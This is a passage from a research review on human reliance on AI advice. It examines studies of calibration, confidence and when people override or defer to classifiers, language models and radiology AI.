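| Phase | First estimate | Aid | Final estimate | Weight of advice | Best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate aid | 3.1 | 0.75 | 1.6 | 0.57 | 0.95 |
| Inaccurate aid | 2.9 | 5.0 | 2.75 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
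| Accurate aid again | 2.75 | 0.75 | 1.8 | 0.46 | 0.94 |

People adjusted to the aid's quality and gave the inaccurate aid about the right weight. But they gave the accurate aid far too little weight, and could have halved their errors by copying it. After the inaccurate phase, they trusted the accurate aid even less than before. Their final estimates were worse than in the first phase, even though their unaided estimates had improved.

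Love and colleagues also tested whether people give more or less weight to advice that is far from their own estimate. In each accurate phase, a constant weight best described most participants, meaning that they moved the same fraction of the way toward the advice however far away it was. This was true of 63 people in the first phase and 50 in the last, but only 36 in both. Four people consistently gave distant advice more weight, and nobody consistently gave it less.

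People who give the aid a constant weight are doing the opposite of selective overriding, because they discount it by the same proportion whether their own estimate is good or bad. However, Love and colleagues did not ask participants how confident they were, so the weight may have varied with confidence from trial to trial. The displays were also very similar, so people had little reason to treat them differently.

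Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2021), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, propose a two-stage model in which people first decide whether to respond to the advice at all and then how much to change their answer. In six studies of corporate credit ratings, *When Do Individuals Believe in Themselves Rather Than in Artificial Intelligence?* found that when the AI's rating was further from their own, users revised their estimates more but moved a smaller share of the distance toward it. That is probably a mistake, because the AI outperformed the users, so a large gap would more often mean that the user was far off.

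### When people overrode well

The most favorable result comes from Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, in *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*. They tested 132 people with the same kind of distorted pictures and the same three levels of classifier. Each participant classified 256 pictures, saw the classifier's answer for 192 of them, and received feedback every time. The researchers compared people's accuracy with an upper bound that counts a picture as correct if either the person alone or the classifier alone would have got it right. Participants came close to this bound with all three classifiers.

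Participants also improved when they used classifier A, which was less accurate than they were. Following A in every case would have lowered their accuracy, so they must have used it selectively. The results with B and C are weaker evidence, because participants' accuracy was also close to the classifier's. If both accuracies were close to the bound, overriding the classifier could have improved accuracy only slightly.

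Reaching the bound also doesn't require choosing the right side in every disagreement. The display used shading to show the probability of each of the 16 categories. Suppose the correct answer is "dog", the classifier narrowly favors "cat" over "dog", and the person narrowly favors "bear" over "dog". Each would be wrong alone, but the person might see from the shading that "dog" is also likely and choose it. Some of the gain may therefore have come from combining clues rather than from knowing when to override.

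Tejeda and colleagues instead measured success by calculating how accurate participants would have been with thousands of randomly chosen switching policies, then ranking the actual policies among them. The average participant's policy beat 97% of the random ones with classifier A, 87% with B and 92% with C. With B and C, though, participants were only about as accurate as the classifier alone, so someone who always followed it would have ranked about as high. For each combination of the person's confidence and the classifier's, the best policies either always accept the advice or never do, while people accepted it some of the time.

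### When confidence was nearly useless

*Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* reports a very different result for faces. Its 295 participants judged whether each of 80 faces was real or synthetic. Each face appeared next to a prediction. One group was told that the predictions came from an AI, and the other that they came from humans. The researchers had made up the predictions, and half were wrong. Participants rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5.

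The very low meta-d′ mentioned earlier, about 0.1, comes from this experiment. Participants' d′ was about 0.9, so their confidence reflected little of the evidence behind their answers. For an observer who favors neither answer, a meta-d′ of 0.1 corresponds to a type 2 AUC of about 0.52. Participants therefore had some understanding of their own judgments, but very little, although the researchers call it fair because more confident answers were more often right.

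The researchers also conclude that people used the guidance strategically, because their answers matched 76% of the right predictions and only 43% of the wrong ones. But people who ignored the guidance would show the same pattern. If they were right 67% of the time, the baseline the researchers took from an earlier study, they would match 67% of the right predictions and 33% of the wrong ones. That is a gap of 34 points, and the actual gap was 33. The guidance shifted answers about ten points toward whatever it recommended, right or wrong. Overall accuracy was 66%, no better than the baseline.

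A person who is right 67% of the time, and whose confidence doesn't indicate when they are right, should ignore predictions that are right only half the time. Participants who said they had not used the guidance were right 70% of the time, compared with 62% for those who said they had always used it. Even those who said "always" matched the guidance on only 50 of the 80 faces, so people's reports of their own reliance were inaccurate too.

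Other experiments with faces fall between these extremes. In face matching, people decide whether two photographs show the same person. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (2026), participants made a decision, saw the AI's advice, then decided again and rated their confidence in the second decision. They were more confident when they rejected wrong advice than when they rejected right advice, so their confidence distinguished beneficial from harmful overrides, at least on average. But when they correctly switched to the AI's answer, they were no more confident than when they made a mistake.

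*Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (2026), which also used face matching, found that accuracy fell steeply in every experiment when the AI was wrong. It discusses whether to show AI predictions from the start, and cites preliminary evidence that people follow wrong advice less if they decide for themselves first.

### Does familiarity explain the difference?

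Tejeda Lemus and colleagues offer three reasons for their participants' success: people are experts at recognizing everyday objects and so know how well they can do it, rating confidence encourages reflection, and feedback taught participants how far to trust the classifier. The second reason cannot explain the contrast with the face experiment, because participants in the face experiment also rated their confidence.

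Familiarity is a plausible explanation. Most people have spent their lives recognizing dogs and chairs and have usually found out when they were wrong, but few have ever learned whether a face they took for real was synthetic. However, the two experiments also differed in several other ways.

| | Distorted pictures | Real or synthetic faces |
|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | 16 | 2 |
| Difficulty | From nearly perfect accuracy to nearly chance | Only faces that 64% to 84% of people had judged correctly |
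| Aid | Real classifiers of three qualities | Invented predictions, half of them wrong |
| Feedback | After every picture | On practice faces only |

The range of difficulty probably matters a great deal. Rahnev found that mixing easy and hard cases raises measured sensitivity, and anyone can see that a heavily distorted picture is hard. The set of faces excluded the easiest and hardest ones, so this cue was largely missing.

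The number of possible answers also matters. People cannot tell which of their guesses are lucky, and half of all guesses between two answers are right by chance. With 16 answers, a blind guess is right only once in 16 times, so answers given with low confidence are mostly wrong. The same degree of self-knowledge would therefore produce a clearer relation between confidence and accuracy with 16 answers than with two.

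None of these experiments fairly tested familiarity, which would require changing only the subject and keeping difficulty, feedback and the number of answers the same. But a series of experiments on delegation shows that familiar pictures are not enough.

### What people handed over

Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, asked people recruited online to classify 100 photographs of animals and everyday objects, each with ten possible labels illustrated with examples. In the first experiment, 149 people worked alone, and 154 others could hand any photograph over to an AI whose accuracy they knew but whose answers they did not see. The researchers then used the answers of another 146 people to simulate the reverse, in which the AI handed a photograph to a person whenever its estimated chance of being right fell below 71.7%, the average accuracy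 of people working alone.

| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People who could delegate to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| AI that could delegate to people | 87.0% |
| Correct if either the person or the AI is right | 89.9% |

People who could delegate to the AI did worse than the AI alone, and not reliably better than people working without it. When the AI delegated to people instead, it gained ten points, and only three of the 146 simulated pairs did worse than the AI alone. So people knew enough to correct many of the AI's mistakes, but did not keep the right photographs for themselves when they chose which to delegate.

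With perfect hindsight, people would have delegated to the AI exactly the photographs they were going to get wrong, 28% of the total. The AI would have classified about 64% of those correctly, which gives the 89.9% overall accuracy in the last row. Participants' actual choices were only loosely related to difficulty. Among photographs that at least 70% of people classified correctly, the delegation rate fell from about 18% for the hardest to 2% for the easiest. Among the 41 harder photographs, it was close to 18% whether two in five people misclassified the photograph or four in five did.

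Fügener and colleagues considered three explanations. People might not know which photographs they would get wrong, might not know a good rule for delegating, or might be unwilling to use the AI. The researchers tested these explanations in a second experiment with 453 people. Everyone rated their certainty about each photograph from 1 to 4. One group chose freely which photographs to delegate. The researchers advised a second group to keep only photographs rated 4, and applied that rule automatically to a third. The last column shows the expected accuracy if people had delegated the same share of photographs at random, based on figures from the first experiment.

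| Group | Share delegated | Accuracy | Random delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 13% | 74.8% | 72.4% |
| Rule explained | 34% | 76.7% | 73.5% |
| Rule enforced | 34% | 77.5% | 73.5% |

In the free-choice group, people were right on 43%, 52%, 68% and 87% of the photographs they kept at certainty levels 1 to 4. The rule therefore made sense, since they were more accurate than the AI (77%) only at level 4. Once people knew the rule, they delegated more than twice as often. But even enforcing it brought accuracy only to the level of the AI alone, about 12 points below the bound. Ignorance of the rule and reluctance to follow it therefore explain at most a small part of the loss.

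Fügener and colleagues conclude that the main cause was that people were poor at judging when they were wrong. Average certainty rose with accuracy on the easier photographs but not on the harder ones. In the free-choice group, average certainty was about 2.8 for photographs that 20% of people classified correctly and 2.9 for those that 60% classified correctly.

These averages for each photograph make people look less self-aware than they were. The rise from 43% to 87% across the certainty levels shows that individuals' confidence was informative, though not informative enough to improve on this AI. With the rule enforced, people and AI together scored half a point more than the AI alone, all of it from the two-thirds of photographs that people kept. On those, people were less than one point more accurate than the AI would have been. If they were right on 87% of them, as in the free-choice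 group, the AI would have been right on about 86%. People kept the photographs they found easy, and the AI would have been right on most of those too. They also made about nine confident mistakes in every 100 photographs, and the rule prevented them from passing any of those photographs to the AI.

People also showed some signs of being unwilling to delegate. Those whose uncertain answers went automatically to the AI reported more certainty than the others did, perhaps to keep control. In a later experiment with blurrier photographs, people working alone were right 48% of the time and the AI 54%, but those who could delegate handed over only 7.6% of the photographs. Either reluctance or overconfidence could explain the low rate.

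The researchers also tested whether feedback helps. About half of the 289 people saw the right answer and the AI's answer after every photograph. They delegated 12.4% of the photographs and were right 54% of the time, compared with 12.0% and 53% in the other group. This suggests that feedback alone did not produce the good results with distorted pictures, but the test was weak. About half of the people in each group delegated one photograph or none, and accuracy was some 20 points lower than in the earlier experiments, which the researchers link to a general drop in the quality of online participants during the pandemic.

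These photographs showed everyday things, so familiarity alone cannot be enough for good self-knowledge. The kind of difficulty may matter more. Noise makes people aware that they could be wrong, but a sharp photograph of an animal that closely resembles another does not.

### Advice from language models

Before 2025, the aids in such experiments were mostly narrow classifiers, which choose one label from a fixed list. A language model also explains its answer, and if it answers before the user has formed a view, the user may have no answer of their own to feel confident about.

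PsyPost's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* (2025) describes a study in which people solved logic problems with ChatGPT. They were highly confident whether their answers were right or wrong. Most pasted the questions into ChatGPT and accepted the output with little checking, and only a few used it to test their own reasoning. The researchers suggest that a fluent explanation can make people overestimate how well they understand a problem, in which case the confidence that should prompt an override comes from the advice itself.

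The effect may not last once the assistant is removed. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, people who had practiced with an AI assistant later took a test without it. The AUC of their confidence did not differ significantly from that of people who had practiced without AI. Both groups underestimated their scores, by 0.5 and 0.9 points out of six. These participants rated answers they had worked out themselves, whereas the people solving logic problems were largely rating ChatGPT's.

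To test overriding directly, experimenters must record people's answers and confidence before the model responds. *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* (2026) records both. But its main measure of harmful reliance counts every final answer that matches a wrong recommendation from ChatGPT, even if the student had already made the same mistake. The study also records whether students changed their answers to match ChatGPT's. Combining this with whether ChatGPT was correct would show how often students gave up a right answer for a wrong one.

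## Comparing people: who gains from an aid

If people improve on an aid by knowing when they are right, people with better self-knowledge should gain more from one. To test this, researchers measure each person's skill and confidence without the aid, then measure how much the aid improves their results. Two large experiments provide such data, one with members of the public judging ages from photographs and one with radiologists reading chest X-rays. In both, people whose average confidence was close to their accuracy tended to gain more than equally skilled people whose confidence was further off. But a person's average confidence can be accurate even if they don't know which of their answers are right, so selective overriding may not explain the link.

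### Guessing ages with an aid

In *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) asked 732 people in the United States to estimate the probability that the person in each of 160 face photographs was over 21. Half the photographs showed people aged 16 to 19, and half showed people aged 23 to 26. The researchers randomly chose 493 participants to see an AI's estimate beside half of the photographs, while the other 239 worked without the AI. They told the aided group that the AI was more accurate than the average person but less accurate than the best, and they gave neither group the correct answers.

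Each probability gives both an answer and a level of confidence. A participant who says 80% is answering "over 21" with 80% confidence, and one who says 30% is answering "under 21" with 70% confidence.

The aid raised average accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from 65.5%. But the AI alone was right on about 76% of the photographs, and 68% of the aided participants would have done better by copying its answers.

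Caplin and colleagues also report people's accuracy separately for the photographs that the AI got right and those it got wrong, which shows roughly how selectively people used it. People working alone were right on 70% of the photographs that the AI got right and 53% of those it got wrong, so people and the AI tended to struggle with the same faces. With the aid, people were right on about 84% of the photographs that the AI got right, but only 36% of those it got wrong.

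Assuming nobody abandoned an answer that the AI supported, people kept about 67% of their right answers when the AI's advice was wrong and gave up 45% of their wrong answers when its advice was right. These shares add up to 112%, compared with the 100% expected if people chose their overrides at random. People were somewhat selective, but not enough to match the AI.

### Skill, calibration and benefit

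Caplin and colleagues measured participants' skill and calibration on the 80 photographs that everyone judged without the AI. Skill is the share of right answers. The calibration score is the absolute gap between average confidence and accuracy, with a minus sign so that higher scores are better. Someone who is right 65% of the time scores −10 whether their average confidence is 75% or 55%. This score is a looser measure than ECE. About 80% of participants were overconfident. Across all participants, confidence exceeded accuracy by an average of 10.6 points.

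The researchers then used a regression to predict accuracy on the other 80 photographs:

Accuracy = 66.0 + 4.0 × skill + 0.2 × calibration + aid × (6.2 − 2.2 × skill + 1.4 × calibration)

"Aid" is 1 for people in the aided group and 0 for everyone else. Skill and calibration are measured in standard deviations from the average. The part in parentheses is the benefit of the aid, which was smaller for more skilled people and larger for better-calibrated ones. Among equally skilled people, those whose calibration was one standard deviation higher benefited by 1.4 points more, about 20% of the average benefit.

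The table shows what the regression predicts for people one standard deviation above or below average on each trait.

| Skill | Calibration | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with the aid | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Good | 62.2% | 71.9% | +9.7 |
| Low | Poor | 61.8% | 68.8% | +7.0 |
| High | Good | 70.1% | 75.5% | +5.4 |
| High | Poor | 69.8% | 72.4% | +2.6 |

People with low skill and good calibration gained the most from the AI, but skilled people still performed better with it than equally calibrated people with less skill. Even people who were both skilled and well calibrated scored slightly below the AI's 76%.

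The calibration score did not predict accuracy among people who never saw the AI. It should have if it were picking up skill that the first measure missed, which was possible because 80 photographs measure skill imperfectly. Caplin and colleagues also corrected for measurement error by repeatedly splitting the 80 photographs in two and using the scores from one half to correct those from the other. The correction raised the estimated effect of calibration on the benefit from 1.4 to 1.8 points but made the estimate less certain.

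### Self-knowledge or lower confidence

The result is harder to interpret because the calibration score depends partly on accuracy. For an overconfident person, the score equals accuracy minus average confidence. So if two overconfident people are equally accurate, the less confident one is better calibrated. Since most participants were overconfident, the regression mainly compares more and less confident people of equal accuracy. The less confident ones may have gained more because they followed the AI more often, which usually helps when the AI is better than they are.

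The separate results for right and wrong advice fit this explanation. When the AI was right, people who were one standard deviation more overconfident gained 2.5 points less from its advice. When it was wrong, they lost 1.9 points less, although this estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. Caplin and colleagues also cite a hiring experiment by Dargnies and colleagues in which more confident participants were less likely to replace all their choices with an algorithm's.

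Studying underconfident people could help separate the two explanations. They should gain less from an aid than well-calibrated people of equal skill if self-knowledge matters, but more if low confidence itself helps. Caplin and colleagues found no significant difference between the effects of underconfidence and overconfidence, but they had too few underconfident participants for a useful test.

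The calibration score also doesn't measure metacognitive sensitivity. In the earlier worked example, Ann, who was 70% confident every time, would have a perfect score, while Ben, who could identify his own errors, would score −22. Ann knows her own accuracy well enough to conclude that she should always follow an AI that is right 76% of the time, but only Ben could do better than the AI. Most participants ended up less accurate than the AI, so much of the benefit of calibration probably came from deferring to it more often, as Ann should.

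In one check, Caplin and colleagues replaced the calibration score with a measure that does partly reflect sensitivity. They estimated how steeply the actual odds that someone was over 21 rose with the odds that a participant stated. A slope of 1 is ideal, and both overconfidence and poor sensitivity lower it. Someone who is always 90% confident but right 70% of the time has a slope of about 0.39. Someone with zero confidence bias can have a similar slope, about 0.41, if they are 51% confident in half their answers and 89% confident in the other half, but right 70% of the time in each. People with better slopes also gained more from the aid, but this check cannot show whether overconfidence or poor sensitivity limited the gains.

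A more direct test, using the same data, would be to see whether each participant's type 2 AUC predicts the benefit. Each participant gave 80 unaided answers with a confidence level for each, which is enough to calculate the AUC. By Rahnev's estimates, individual scores from that many answers would be moderately reliable.

The researchers randomized who received the aid but not how well calibrated people were, so other differences between people could also explain the result. Participants had to state probabilities and, when they had the aid, interpret the AI's probabilities too. People who are comfortable with percentages may therefore have scored better on calibration and also understood the AI better. The estimate barely changed when the researchers controlled for demographics or for scores on a short reasoning test, but neither measures skill with probabilities. To find out whether better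 calibration causes larger gains, researchers have to change people's self-confidence.

### Would better calibration reduce inequality?

Caplin and colleagues also estimated how the aid affected inequality between participants, measured by the interquartile range, the gap in predicted accuracy between the person at the 75th percentile and the person at the 25th. They then used the regression to predict how large this gap would be if everyone's confidence equaled their accuracy.

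| | Actual calibration | Perfect calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Without the aid | 5.8 points | 5.8 points |
| With the aid | 3.9 points | 2.3 points |

The aid reduced the gap by 34%, and with perfect calibration it would have reduced it by a predicted 61%. Less skilled people were also worse calibrated, so perfect calibration would increase the aid's benefit most for those who started with the lowest accuracy.

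This link between low skill and poor calibration is partly arithmetic. If two people are both 75% confident but one is right 60% of the time and the other 70%, the less skilled person is overconfident by 15 points and the other by 5. The prediction also assumes that correcting people's confidence would produce the gains associated with good calibration in the regression. If those gains came from following the AI more often, telling people to copy it would help even more. Everyone who did so would score about 76%, and the gap between more and less skilled people would disappear.

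### How radiologists misused an aid

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026; experiment first reported in 2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues tested 227 radiologists on a task they do for a living, reading chest X-rays. The radiologists read X-rays from 324 past patients and stated the probability of various findings, such as an opacity in the lungs. Along with the X-ray, they saw an AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both, or neither. The AI had analyzed only the X-ray. To decide which answers to treat as correct, the researchers averaged the probabilities given by five experienced chest radiologists and counted a finding as present if the average exceeded 50%.

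The experiment had three designs. In one, 159 radiologists read different patients with and without the AI. In another, 33 read the same patients under every condition, with at least two weeks between readings. The remaining 35 read 50 patients without the AI and then reread them with it.

For the two main types of finding, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When radiologists saw its predictions, their probability estimates moved 18% closer to the AI's but, on average, no closer to the experts' verdict. Access to clinical history reduced the average distance from that verdict by 4%. Radiologists therefore had useful information that the AI lacked, but did not combine it well with the AI's predictions.

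Gains and losses canceled out in the average. The AI helped when it confidently predicted that a finding was absent, and did harm when its prediction was uncertain. It also helped radiologists who had been unsure without it and harmed those who had been confident that a finding was absent.

The pattern for confident and unsure radiologists is weaker evidence, because chance could produce some of it. A radiologist who gives an unusually low probability on one reading will tend to give a higher one on the next, with or without an AI. Since most findings were absent, this would look as if the AI had made confident radiologists less accurate. The results sorted by the AI's prediction do not have this problem.

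To explain the losses, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how radiologists combined the AI's evidence with their own judgment. In terms of odds, their best-fitting model is:

Odds with the AI = (odds without the AI)^0.88 × (strength of the AI's evidence)^0.26

An ideal radiologist would use 1 for both exponents and count only what the AI adds to their own reading. Suppose a radiologist thinks a finding is 20% likely (odds of 1 to 4), and the AI provides new evidence of 4 to 1 in favor of the finding. These balance, so the radiologist should arrive at a probability of 50%, but with the estimated exponents they arrive at about 30%. Agarwal and colleagues call this underweighting *automation neglect*.

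Underweighting alone could not have made the radiologists worse, because moving part of the way in the right direction would still have helped, though less than moving all the way. The researchers therefore propose that radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own judgment, although both came from the same X-ray. They call this mistake *signal dependence neglect*.

For example, the experts judged the two main types of finding present in about 15% of cases, so an AI prediction of 30% looks like evidence that one is present. But a radiologist who has already noticed a suspicious shadow may put the probability at 50%. The AI's 30% may reflect the same shadow, and if the AI usually gives a higher number for such shadows, its prediction may even be a reason for doubt. In that case, a radiologist who treats the prediction as new evidence of a finding will raise their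 estimate when they should lower it.

The data fit this account. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, radiologists who saw it gave higher probabilities on average, although combining the evidence ideally would have led to lower ones. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that radiologists moved in the wrong direction in 22.5% of assessments. These errors differ from overconfidence in one's own answers. The pattern of gains and losses remained after the researchers corrected each radiologist's stated probabilities for overconfidence or underconfidence.

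Agarwal and colleagues recommend that hospitals give most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its prediction, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes. But 48% of the radiologists did improve with the AI.

### Which radiologists gained

*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) cites an analysis by Yu and colleagues (2024) of 140 of these radiologists, in which unaided performance did not consistently predict improvement with the aid. Agarwal and colleagues report that experience did not reliably predict it either.

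Analyses of who gains from an aid can easily find a false link between low skill and large gains. If a radiologist happens to misread an X-ray without the AI, that mistake both lowers their measured skill and makes their improvement with the AI look larger. Yu and colleagues avoided this by measuring skill and improvement on separate cases. Martin similarly leaves each patient out when calculating the skill and calibration scores used to predict improvement on that patient.

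Martin, a coauthor of Caplin and colleagues' study, applied its approach to all 227 radiologists and 15 findings, counting a radiologist's answer as "present" if the stated probability was above 50%. Average accuracy was 90.09% without the AI and 90.61% with it. This is compatible with Agarwal and colleagues' results because their main analysis covers two findings and measures how far each probability was from the experts' verdict.

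The table shows how many points of improvement were associated with one standard deviation more skill or calibration. The *p*-value is the probability of seeing an association at least this strong if there were no real association.

| Traits in the regression | Skill | Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Skill only | −0.339 (*p* = 0.052) | |
| Calibration only | | −0.009 (*p* = 0.960) |
| Both | −0.685 (*p* = 0.005) | 0.493 (*p* = 0.026) |

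Calibration predicted improvement only among radiologists of similar skill. The figures imply a correlation of about 0.7 between calibration and skill, so well-calibrated radiologists were usually skilled too. That left them less room to improve, which canceled out the benefit of their calibration. A hospital that gave the AI only to its best-calibrated radiologists would not have gained more than one that chose at random. Agarwal and colleagues cite Martin for the claim that better-calibrated radiologists gain more, but omit the condition that the radiologists be similarly skilled.

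Because skill and calibration are so strongly correlated, relatively few radiologists combine high skill with poor calibration or low skill with good calibration. Separating the effects of the two traits in the regression depends on these radiologists, so the estimate for calibration is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.93 points.

Martin repeated the analysis in many ways. The calibration result was stronger in some versions, including one that used other participating radiologists as the standard instead of the five experts, and weaker or less certain in several others.

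| Version of the analysis | Radiologists | Calibration coefficient | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 227 | 0.493 | 0.026 |
| Equal weight for each radiologist | 227 | 0.501 | 0.054 |
| ECE instead of the average gap | 227 | 0.363 | 0.238 |
| Only readings with clinical history | 227 | 0.263 | 0.239 |
| Approximate sample used by Yu and colleagues | 140 | 0.337 | 0.246 |
| Different patients with and without the AI | 159 | 0.481 | 0.174 |
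| Same patients, at least two weeks apart | 33 | 0.153 | 0.302 |
| Same patients, AI always second | 35 | 0.812 | 0.009 |

All the coefficients are positive, and smaller groups give less certain results. The ECE version is more concerning because it includes all 227 radiologists. Martin calculated ECE from the stated probability of each finding, in ten bins. If improvement depends on matching confidence to reality, this stricter measure should predict improvement at least as well, unless it is much noisier. When Martin used overconfidence instead of the size of the gap, more overconfident radiologists gained less, as in the age experiment, but this result was also not significant (*p* = 0.121).

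Of the three designs, the association was strongest in the one where radiologists always saw the AI on their second reading, so their improvement may partly come from looking at the X-ray again. It was weakest in the cleanest comparison, where radiologists read the same patients under every condition, weeks apart. But that group had only 33 radiologists, and its result is also compatible with an association almost as strong as in the main analysis. Martin did not preregister the analysis, so it adds some support to Caplin and colleagues' finding but is not a strict test of it.

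Martin's measure of accuracy is another weakness, because most of the 15 findings are rare. Based on the frequencies that Agarwal and colleagues report, someone who called every finding absent on every X-ray would be right about 94% of the time, more often than the average radiologist with or without the AI. Radiologists with low accuracy may therefore be those who report too many findings, and some of their improvement may come from fewer false alarms. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the typical radiologist considered a missed finding twice as bad as a false alarm. Such a radiologist should act on a finding once it seems about 33% likely, but one who rightly orders a follow-up at 40% would still count as having answered "absent". Martin's calibration score has the same weakness, because it compares confidence with this measure of accuracy.

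## Experiments that change self-confidence

To test whether better calibration improves people's use of an aid, researchers usually give them feedback on how often they were right and how confident they felt. This feedback tends to reveal the correct answers too, so people may get better at the task as well as at judging their own accuracy, and the two effects are hard to separate.

### Miscalibration and errors

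Ma and colleagues first measured how calibration is related to reliance, without trying to change anyone's confidence. They asked 94 people recruited online to predict whether each of 20 people earned more than $50,000 a year, based on eight facts such as age, occupation and weekly working hours. Participants gave an answer and a confidence level between 50% and 100%, saw an aid's prediction, and then gave a final answer. On ten profiles, the aid had an average confidence of 90% and was right on nine. On the other ten, it had an average confidence of 60% and was right on six. About half the participants also saw the aid's confidence.

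People with a higher expected calibration error (ECE) tended to have higher rates of under-reliance (a correlation of 0.40) and over-reliance (0.34). Ma and colleagues treat this as a reason to try to correct people's confidence. But differences in skill could produce the same correlations, since all three measures depend partly on how often people are right on their own. If two people ignore the aid and always report 80% confidence, but one is right 75% of the time and the other 60%, the less skilled person will typically score worse on all three.

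Ma and colleagues also looked at individual disagreements. They call confidence mismatched when someone feels sure of a wrong answer or unsure of a right one. People's final answers were wrong more often when their confidence was mismatched, which suggests that they acted on their confidence, keeping wrong answers they felt sure of and giving up right ones they doubted. This result is weaker evidence that an intervention would help, because nobody can spot a mismatch without already knowing the right answer.

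He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, studied the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of people who are bad at a task to overrate how well they do it. Their 249 participants answered six logic questions, each with four possible answers. After answering each question, they saw an aid's answer and could change their own. The aid was right on four of the six questions. At the end, participants estimated how many of their six final answers were right. Of the 63 people with the lowest scores, 46 overrated themselves, compared with seven of the 63 with the highest scores.

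| Estimate of own score | Final accuracy | Switched when they disagreed with the aid | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | 72% | 50% | 65% | 67% |
| Accurate | 61% | 53% | 58% | 41% |
| Too high | 45% | 32% | 27% | 27% |

He and colleagues conclude that people who overrate themselves rely too little on the aid. The last column is hard to reconcile with this conclusion. People who overrated themselves should have kept more of their right answers when the aid was wrong, but they kept fewer than either of the other groups.

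The way the researchers sorted people could account for much of the pattern. Someone who expects to get four answers right counts as accurate with a score of four, as an overestimator with three, and as an underestimator with five. At this level of difficulty, luck alone makes scores on six questions vary with a standard deviation of about 1.2. Some people were therefore classed as overestimators because they happened to reject good advice or accept bad advice. This means the researchers sorted people partly by how well they used the aid, which is what they were trying to explain.

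### Ways to correct confidence

In their second study, Ma and colleagues compared three ways of improving calibration. The 241 participants predicted incomes without an aid, so advice could not affect their confidence.

| Method | What participants did | Accuracy compared with no method | ECE compared with no method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking of the opposite (57 people) | Named facts that favored the other answer and the likeliest reason they were wrong, then rated their confidence | Higher | Lower |
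| Betting (67 people) | Bet up to ten coins on their answer, then rated their confidence | Higher | No significant difference |
| Feedback (55 people) | Practiced on 20 other profiles and learned each time whether they had been right, overconfident or underconfident, then saw a chart of their accuracy at each level of confidence | Higher | Lower |

Ma and colleagues suggest that betting failed to improve calibration because losing coins was not motivating enough. Ten coins were worth five cents. But the rules of the bet may have been a bigger problem. Participants won the number of coins they bet if they were right and lost that number if they were wrong. People should think their chosen answer to a yes-or-no question is at least 50% likely to be right, so they should expect to at least break even on average. Someone who is 55% sure and someone who is 95% sure both do best by betting all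 ten coins. The payments therefore gave people who wanted the most money no reason to work out how confident they should be. A payment based on the Brier score would have given them a reason, because people maximize their expected payment by reporting the probability they actually believe.

Thinking of the opposite worked, but participants found it more demanding and complex than the other methods. Participants who used no method were the worst calibrated, yet they considered their own confidence more appropriate than did those who received feedback or thought of the opposite. The people who most need to correct their confidence may therefore see little reason to do so.

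Feedback does not always improve calibration. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Beyond Awareness*, used the same income task and closely copied Ma and colleagues' feedback. They gave it to all 159 participants, 53 of whom then judged 20 more profiles without an aid. This group was right 62% of the time during the feedback and 60% afterward. Cau and Spano classed 42 of the 53 as overconfident during the feedback and 44 afterward, meaning that their average confidence was more than five points above their accuracy.

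This comparison is less informative than Ma and colleagues' because it has no group without feedback. The feedback may also have started to work during the practice profiles, leaving less room for improvement later. Still, people who had just seen a chart of their own overconfidence remained mostly overconfident. Cau and Spano also cite an experiment by Martin and Mandel (2025) in which neither learning the right answers nor receiving a score for one's stated probabilities reduced overconfidence.

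A difference in the profiles may explain part of the disagreement. Cau and Spano chose ten people who earned above $50,000 and ten who earned below it, while Ma and colleagues tried to preserve the distribution in the data. In the full dataset, about three-quarters of people earn $50,000 or less. If Ma and colleagues' profiles had a similar mix, participants could have learned from the feedback that "below" was usually right, which would have made them more accurate and justified more confidence. This lesson would not have helped with Cau and Spano's balanced profiles.

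### Using an aid after feedback

Ma and colleagues chose feedback for their third study because it improved calibration without making the task less pleasant. After receiving feedback, 57 people judged 20 profiles with the aid. Another 60 people started with the aid after a few demonstration tasks. Everyone saw the aid's confidence and answered before seeing its advice.

| Measure | Effect of the feedback |
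|---|---|
| ECE | Lower |
| Accuracy before advice | Higher |
| Final accuracy | Higher |
| Under-reliance | Lower |
| Over-reliance | No significant change |
| Accuracy with initial disagreement | No significant change |
| Switch fraction | No significant change |
| Disagreements in which people followed the more confident side | More |

After seeing the aid's advice, people in the feedback group were more accurate than the aid alone, which was right 75% of the time. They were already right 78% of the time before seeing the advice, and it did not raise their accuracy significantly. Most of their advantage over the other group therefore seems to have come from answering better on their own.

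The feedback session also gave people 20 extra profiles with the right answers, from which they could learn which facts predict a high income. Ma and colleagues suggest that it may have made them think more carefully, too. They recommend using such feedback for training, and recognize that better unaided answers contributed to the gain. The improvement therefore cannot be credited entirely to better-calibrated confidence.

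The drop in under-reliance has the same problem, since better first answers lower that rate even if people treat the aid as before. Accuracy on cases where the person and the aid initially disagree depends less on unaided skill, as Ma and colleagues point out, and it did not change significantly. Experimenters could separate the effects of training and calibration by showing two groups the same correct answers but giving only one group feedback on its confidence.

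The clearest sign that people used the aid differently is that they more often chose whichever answer had higher confidence, their own or the aid's. This usually makes sense, since the more confident answer is more likely to be right when both the person and the aid are well calibrated. However, people could do this without knowing any more about which of their answers were right. Someone who always reported 78% confidence would follow the aid when its confidence was 90% and override it when its confidence was 60%. Ma and colleagues measured calibration but not sensitivity, so we can't tell whether people learned to recognize their errors or only how accurate they were in general.

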